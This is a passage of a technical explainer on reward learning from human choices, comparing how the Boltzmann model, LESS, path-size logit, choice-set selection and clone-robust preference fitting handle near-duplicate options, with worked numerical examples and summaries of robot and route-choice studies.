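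| Observed push | Boltzmann | LESS | Plan and corrected trajectory only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 4.1 to 1 for "table" | 2.8 to 1 for "table" | 1.5 to 1 for "table" |
| Sideways, medium | 1.8 to 1 for "laptop" | 2.6 to 1 for "laptop" | 1.5 to 1 for "laptop" |
| Twist | 1.5 to 1 for "table" | 1.03 to 1 for "table" | even |

The twist brings no benefit under either hypothesis, but the Boltzmann robot still counts it as evidence for "table". As with demonstrations, the Boltzmann odds for "table" are a fixed multiple of the LESS odds, here 1.47 for every push.

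This factor can build up quickly because a single push may last several time steps. Losey and colleagues assume that the person's interactions are independent given the reward. If a push lasts five time steps and the robot counts each as a new choice from the same five options, the extra factor grows to about 7. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) drops the independence assumption and has the robot reason about how successive corrections are connected. This addresses the repeated counting over time, but not the near-copies available at each time step.

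Raising β, which assumes a more reliable person, doesn't remove the effect either. A proof by Ghosal and colleagues implies that as β grows without limit, the Boltzmann model divides the probability of a hypothesis by the number of options that tie for best under it. Suppose the three sideways pushes are exact copies, and we add a hypothesis "either", under which pushing sideways and pushing down are equally good. Four pushes then tie under "either", so after a push down the Boltzmann odds are 4 to 1 for "table" over "either". LESS counts only two distinct options, so its odds are 2 to 1.

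A wrong guess about the person's strength can distort the robot's inference more than the near-copies do. Suppose the robot wrongly believes that the person could also have pushed the arm 30 centimeters sideways with no extra effort. That push would earn 3 points under "laptop", so the medium sideways push now looks halfhearted and becomes evidence for "table", by 1.4 to 1 under the Boltzmann model and 1.6 to 1 under LESS.

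*I Know What You Meant* analyzes this kind of error for demonstrations. Assuming that people always pick their best option, it proves that a robot that overestimates what a person can do becomes overconfident and may learn the wrong reward, while one that underestimates it at worst learns nothing. In Freedman and colleagues' simulations, however, overestimating tended to make the robot underconfident, so the direction of the error depends on the setting. LESS cannot help in the push example because the imaginary push has no near-copies to discount.

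### When the discount changes nothing

If the choice set contains only the planned and the corrected trajectory, LESS gives the same probabilities as the Boltzmann model. The kernel is symmetric, so both trajectories have the same soft count, 1 plus the similarity between them, and the counts cancel. Jeon and colleagues call this two-option version "improvement". Wang and Fitzgerald's method also compares only the original and corrected motions.

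The soft counts cancel only if the robot computes them from those two trajectories alone. If it computed them from the list of five pushes, the medium sideways push would have a soft count of 2.90 and the plan, whose features match the twist's, would have 1.02. The odds for "laptop" after that push would then be 1.9 to 1 instead of 1.5 to 1.

The discount doesn't change the online weight update either. Dividing the weights of the corrected and planned trajectories by their densities adds terms that don't depend on θ, so the best estimate of θ stays the same. In the five-push example, a push down raises the weight on lowering the mug by 0.10α, however many sideways pushes were possible. An optimum-only normalizer keeps just the best trajectory under each hypothesis, so it also leaves no near-copies for the discount to correct.

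These shortcuts avoid the duplicates problem by leaving out most of what the person could have done. They therefore cannot distinguish the best of many possible pushes from the only push available.

### Evidence from people who pushed a robot

The five-push odds are calculated from assumed rewards and an assumed bandwidth, so they show what each model implies, not how people push. None of Bobu and colleagues' experiments with LESS used corrections.

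Losey and colleagues measured how well their online update works with real pushes, using a JACO arm. They showed participants the desired trajectory, so each task had a known reward. In the first study, ten people corrected an arm that either learned from their pushes or returned to its original plan. With the learning arm, people used less force, spent less time pushing and got a trajectory closer to the desired one (p < 0.0001 for each). These results are good evidence that pushes carry information about the reward, but they don't test a similarity discount, because the update gives the same result with or without one.

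Hoegerman and Losey's comparison of four ways to handle the normalizer is more relevant to this question, because it showed that how alternatives are treated can affect what a robot learns from pushes. However, all four used the Boltzmann model.

Losey and colleagues' second study points to a practical difficulty for LESS, because people evidently changed features they didn't mean to change. Twelve people had to correct either the height of a cup or both its height and its tilt. When the robot updated one weight at a time, it made fewer updates in the wrong direction on both tasks. It also learned more accurate weights when both features needed correcting, but a less accurate height weight when only the height was wrong.

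Such accidents would also affect a similarity kernel. Three sideways pushes that a person regards as the same may tilt the cup by different amounts. If tilt is one of the robot's features and the tilts differ by several bandwidths, each push gets a soft count near 1 and LESS reverts to the Boltzmann model. Measuring similarity only by the feature that each push changed most would group the three pushes again, if the robot identifies that feature correctly.

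## What other ways are there to handle many similar options?

LESS needs features that capture which trajectories a person sees as alike, and it always discounts a trajectory by the full density around it. Researchers have handled similar options in other ways, which change different parts of the calculation and require different knowledge:

| Remedy | What it changes | What the designer has to know |
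|---|---|---|
| LESS | The weight of each trajectory in the choice model | Features for similarity and a bandwidth |
| Path-size correction | The weight of each route in the choice model | Which stretches of road the routes share |
| Narrower choice set | Which trajectories count as alternatives | What the person was able to do |
| Weighted comparisons | How much each answer counts when the reward is fitted | A distance between options and the range of possible options |

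### Routes that share a road

Travel researchers face the duplicates problem when two routes follow the same road most of the way. Their usual remedy is path-size logit, which *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* (2022) calls arguably the most commonly used route choice model. It gives each route r a path size:

PS(r) = Σ [ℓ(a) / L(r)] × [1 / n(a)]

The sum runs over the stretches of road a in the route. ℓ(a) is the length of a stretch, L(r) is the length of the whole route, and n(a) is the number of routes in the choice set that use the stretch. A route that shares no road has a path size of 1. The path size then multiplies the route's usual weight:

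P(r) ∝ exp(V(r)) × PS(r)^κ = exp(V(r) + κ ln PS(r))

V(r) is the reward of the route, and the coefficient κ (kappa) sets the strength of the discount.

Suppose three routes are each 10 km long and equally good. One is entirely separate, and the other two share 8 km before they split. Each of the overlapping routes has a path size of 0.8 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. The probabilities depend on κ:

| κ | Separate route | Each overlapping route |
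|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.21 |

If the two routes overlapped completely, each would have a path size of 1/2. With κ = 1, the separate route would have a probability of 0.50, as the attribute rule requires. With κ = 2, it would have a probability of 0.67, so adding a copy of a route would lower the combined probability of the route and its copy.

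Path size only measures how much of a path is shared with other paths. On the grid with 70 shortest paths to goal A and one to goal B, the paths to A reuse the same 40 steps, so their path sizes add up to only 4.9. The path to B has a path size of 0.59, because its first four steps also lie on paths to A. With κ = 1, the odds of A over B fall from 70:1 to about 8:1. If the goal's location is one of its features, LESS makes the odds 1:1. Path size has a more basic problem with robot arms, because two trajectories that run a centimeter apart share no stretch, so both keep a path size of 1.

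### How strong should the discount be?

The same coefficient can be added to LESS:

P(ξ) ∝ exp(βR(ξ) − κ ln D(ξ))

This formula is the Boltzmann model when κ = 0 and LESS when κ = 1. When n routes coincide completely, each has a path size of 1/n, and the route formula gives the same discount as this one. *Generalized Multivariate Extreme Value Models for Explicit Route Choice Sets* (2018) shows that three overlap models from travel research also reduce to a single formula with a free coefficient on the logarithm of overlap.

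LESS therefore fixes κ, which travel researchers can estimate from data but don't always. For example, *Modeling E-Bike Route Choice in Washington, DC* (Qian, Yin and colleagues, 2026) adds ln PS to the reward without a coefficient, which sets κ to 1.

The path-choice study with 77 people allows a rough estimate of κ. In this family of models, three equally good copies count as 3^(1−κ) options. That number is 1.33 based on the study's counts, so κ = 1 − ln 1.33 / ln 3 = 0.74. The 95% interval runs from about −0.1 to 1.6, which includes both the Boltzmann model and LESS. Bobu and colleagues did not make this calculation, which assumes that all participants shared one reward function.

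That uncertainty affects what a robot learns. In the earlier example with one path on the left of an obstacle and nine on the right, a demonstration of the left path gives odds of 3.5 to 1 for "left" when κ = 0.74, compared with 5.9 to 1 under the Boltzmann model and 2.7 to 1 under LESS. Across the interval for κ, the odds range from 1.6 to 6.1.

A robot cannot estimate κ from a single choice set, because a preference can look like a discount. In the study's trial with four good paths, 41% of people went left. A Boltzmann model fits that share if people value the left path 0.72 more than each right path, and LESS fits it if they value the left path 0.38 less. Telling these explanations apart required the study's control trial. Travel data contain many such contrasts because routes overlap more on some trips than on others, and Qian and colleagues had 89,259 trips. A robot that has seen a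 dozen demonstrations of one task has almost no such variation.

### Should bad alternatives count as copies?

Suppose there are two separate 10 km routes, and a 30 km detour shares 8 km with one of them. Hardly anyone takes the detour, but it lowers that route's path size from 1 to 0.6. With κ = 1, the probability of taking the other 10 km route rises from 0.50 to about 0.63. LESS has the same weakness, since its density counts every similar trajectory, no matter how bad it is.

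*A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion* describes a generalized path size that reduces this effect. When another route r′ shares a stretch with route r, it counts as (c(r)/c(r′))^λ instead of 1, where c is cost and λ is estimated from data. If cost is proportional to length, the detour counts as a third of a route at λ = 1, and the other route's probability falls to 0.56. At λ = 5, that probability is almost exactly 0.50. *A perturbed utility route choice model* (2021) describes an adaptive version that computes the overlap from the choice probabilities.

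LESS could weight neighbors by their rewards in the same way, but the density would then depend on the reward weights θ. The robot would have to recompute it for every hypothesis, and the density of the demonstrated trajectory would no longer cancel when the robot compares hypotheses.

### Overlap in models that learn the reward

Recursive logit avoids listing routes by treating a trip as a series of choices between roads, but its basic form keeps the Boltzmann model's constant ratios between whole routes. Tran and colleagues review several ways around this. Nested recursive logit lets the amount of randomness differ from one road to another, which allows more realistic switching between routes. Perturbed utility models instead calculate how much traffic uses each road, by maximizing

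u·x − Ω(x)

Here x lists the traffic on every road, u lists the roads' rewards, and Ω is a penalty that keeps all the traffic from taking one route. Overlapping routes share entries in x, so the model accounts for their overlap without a separate correction. However, different combinations of routes can produce the same traffic, so the model may not determine the probability that one traveler takes a particular route, which a robot learning from one person needs.

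Newer models learn the reward with a neural network. This can make the reward more accurate, but each extra path still adds its bonus if the probabilities come from the soft value recursion. Tran and colleagues warn that a neural network can predict routes better without identifying why choices are correlated. Two routes might share roads, or one traveler might have lasting habits. They recommend testing models with duplicated links. A researcher could draw the same road twice on the map and check whether the model then sends more people along it.

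### When the robot assumes the wrong alternatives

Another approach keeps the Boltzmann formula and changes the list of alternatives. In the example with nine right-hand paths, deleting eight of them gives odds of 2.7 to 1 after either demonstration, the same as LESS. But the designer has to know which paths the person regards as copies in order to choose which ones to delete.

The list can be wrong in more serious ways. Freedman and colleagues give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging is all they notice. A robot that assumes they also considered the cheaper, larger pack concludes that they like flashy packaging and high prices.

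To measure the damage, Freedman and colleagues simulated people in four grid worlds with a goal and patches of lava. Each simulated person gave the best demonstration in their choice set. The robot inferred the reward once with the person's real set and once with a wrong one, and then planned a route from each posterior. Regret is the true reward it lost by using the wrong set, so a negative value means that the mistake helped. Each row of the table averages 24 cases:

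| Robot's set compared with the person's | Who has the best option | Mean regret | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out some options | Both | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| Adds options | Both | −0.04 | 0.49 |
| Leaves out some and adds others | Both | −0.001 | 0.60 |
| Adds options | Only the robot's set | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| Leaves out some and adds others | Only the robot's set | 2.06 | 6.38 |

The median regret was zero in every row because the robot's plan often stayed the same. The large average in the last row comes from a few very large regrets, the highest being 24.7. These occur when the demonstration is the best the person can do but the worst option in the robot's choice set, so the robot learns the opposite of what the person wants. Freedman and colleagues suggest erring toward a large choice set, which is more likely to contain everything the person considered.

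Near-copies can still do harm when this advice is followed. The simulation drew choice sets at random, so the added options did not consistently favor one reward. Nine copies on the right of an obstacle, however, always increase the robot's normalizer for a reward that favors the right.

In a separate test, the robot learned a badly wrong reward, with a regret of 0.67, because it considered one path that the simulated person did not. The person considered only demonstrations that end at the goal, all of which crossed lava in that grid. The robot also considered a path that avoids the lava but never reaches the goal, and it treated the person's choice as a rejection of that path. LESS wouldn't correct this mistake, because the extra path is a distinct option.

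### Comparing a demonstration with worse versions of itself

*I Know What You Meant* recommends erring toward a choice set that is too small. In its main example, a person steering a robot arm with a joystick wants to keep a cup of coffee upright but can't control the arm well enough.

Suppose the person's best attempt tilts the cup by 30 degrees. Every 10 degrees of tilt subtracts 1 point under the hypothesis "upright" and adds 1 point under "pour". If the robot models the person's options as 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 degrees, the Boltzmann model at β = 1 gives odds of 7.4 to 1 for "pour". If it models them as 30, 40 and 50 degrees, the odds are 7.4 to 1 for "upright".

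The method builds such a set from the demonstrations themselves, by adding three kinds of altered trajectory:

- Noisy versions bend the trajectory slightly at random, as a slip of the joystick would.
- Sparse versions stay close to the demonstration but use fewer or smaller joystick commands.
- Consistent versions also stay close to it but change the commands as little as possible.

The robot then applies the ordinary Boltzmann formula to the demonstrations and these alternatives. People rarely demonstrate bad options on purpose, so a robot that instead waited for the person to show everything they can do might never see some options. If two options' rewards differ by 1 and β = 5, the chance of seeing the worse one at least once in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%.

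This method deliberately fills the choice set with similar trajectories, which LESS would discount. The effect of combining the two methods depends on what else is in the set. Suppose the set contains the 30-degree demonstration, three noisy versions that tilt the cup by 34 degrees, and a sparse version that tilts it by 50. The Boltzmann odds for "upright" are 4.1 to 1. LESS, counting identical feature vectors once, raises them to 5.5 because it shifts weight from the noisy versions to the much worse 50-degree trajectory. Without the sparse version, LESS lowers the odds from 1.8 to 1.5.

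Ten students tested the method by steering a seven-joint arm in three tasks: dropping trash into a bin behind an obstacle, stacking a marker, and carrying coffee. They gave three to five demonstrations of each task. The method was compared with one that allowed for every possible trajectory and one that used only noisy versions of the demonstrations. It learned more accurate reward weights than either, and the robot lost less reward when it acted on those weights. Participants also rated the method higher (p < 0.01).

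The researchers designed each task so that nobody could demonstrate the ideal movement. In the coffee task, for example, moving the arm across the table also tilted the cup. This favors a small choice set, since a larger one would include better movements than the participants could demonstrate. Freedman and colleagues also found positive average regret when the robot's assumed choice set included a better option that the person lacked. Their case for a large set depends mainly on cases where the person can already give the best demonstration. A designer choosing between the two recommendations therefore needs to know how capable the person is, which neither LESS nor a path-size correction can determine.

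### Duplicates in pairwise comparisons

Near-copies can distort learning even when every choice has only two options. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) studies how developers train language models on human preferences. People pick the better of two answers, and an algorithm fits a single reward function to all the choices. Each person follows the Boltzmann model, but different people can have different rewards.

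In their example, 40% of people rank three answers a, b, c from best to worst, 30% rank them c, a, b, and 30% rank them b, c, a. The table shows how often each answer wins. The averages include a comparison of each answer with itself, which counts as 0.50:

| Answer | Against a | Against b | Against c | Average | Average after copying c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
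| b | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| c | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.48 |

Most people prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a, so no single reward function can match these results. The standard algorithm, regularized maximum likelihood, ranks the answers by their average result against the others. Adding a copy of c makes the contest against c count twice. Since b usually beats c and a usually loses to c, b overtakes a, although nobody's preferences have changed.

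Copies do harm here by changing which comparisons dominate the data. LESS addresses a different cause, in which copies enlarge the normalizer. That cannot happen in a comparison, where the normalizer has only two terms. If everyone shared one reward function, a single fit could match every pair, and with enough data copies would matter only slightly, through the regularization term that keeps the rewards small.

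Procaccia and colleagues correct this by giving each answer x a weight w(x) and minimizing

−Σ w(x) w(y) p(x beats y) ln[exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + exp(r(y)))] + (λ/2) Σ w(x) r(x)²

The first sum runs over pairs of answers, p is the share of comparisons that x won, r is the learned reward, and λ is the strength of the regularization. An answer's weight is the fraction of the space of all possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Exact copies split their weight equally, so answer a returns to first place in the example.

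They prove that this method is robust to approximate clones and that the standard one is not. Robustness means that for any tolerance δ there is a distance ε such that adding an answer within ε of an existing one changes no learned reward by more than δ. The new answer's reward must also be within δ of the original's. The proof requires three conditions:

1. Each person's reward changes gradually, by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between two answers.
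2. The share of comparisons that each answer wins in the data equals its true share in the population.
3. The data contain every pair of answers at least once.

The theorem doesn't say how small ε has to be, so it gives no guarantee for copies that are only fairly close. The last two conditions are also hard to meet, because developers often generate new answers for each comparison. Procaccia and colleagues therefore tested the method on data in which each answer appeared only once. A language model wrote descriptions of Paris and simulated people who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding near-copies changed the topic that the standard method rewarded most from romance to art, but left the weighted rewards roughly the same. The test used one prompt and simulated people, and the researchers draw no conclusion about how common near-copies are in practice.

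A robot that asks many people to compare pairs of trajectories could have the same problem. LESS wouldn't fix it, because its discount cancels when the choice set contains only two trajectories.

The weights could also replace the density in LESS, which would remove the need for a bandwidth. In the earlier example, four equally good paths lie at −1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. If possible positions run from −1.5 to 1.5, the left path is the closest one for 48% of that range, so its probability would be 0.48, almost the same as under LESS with σ = 0.5. If the range runs from −1 to 3, the probability drops to 0.24. The designer would therefore have to decide where the space of possible trajectories ends instead of choosing σ.
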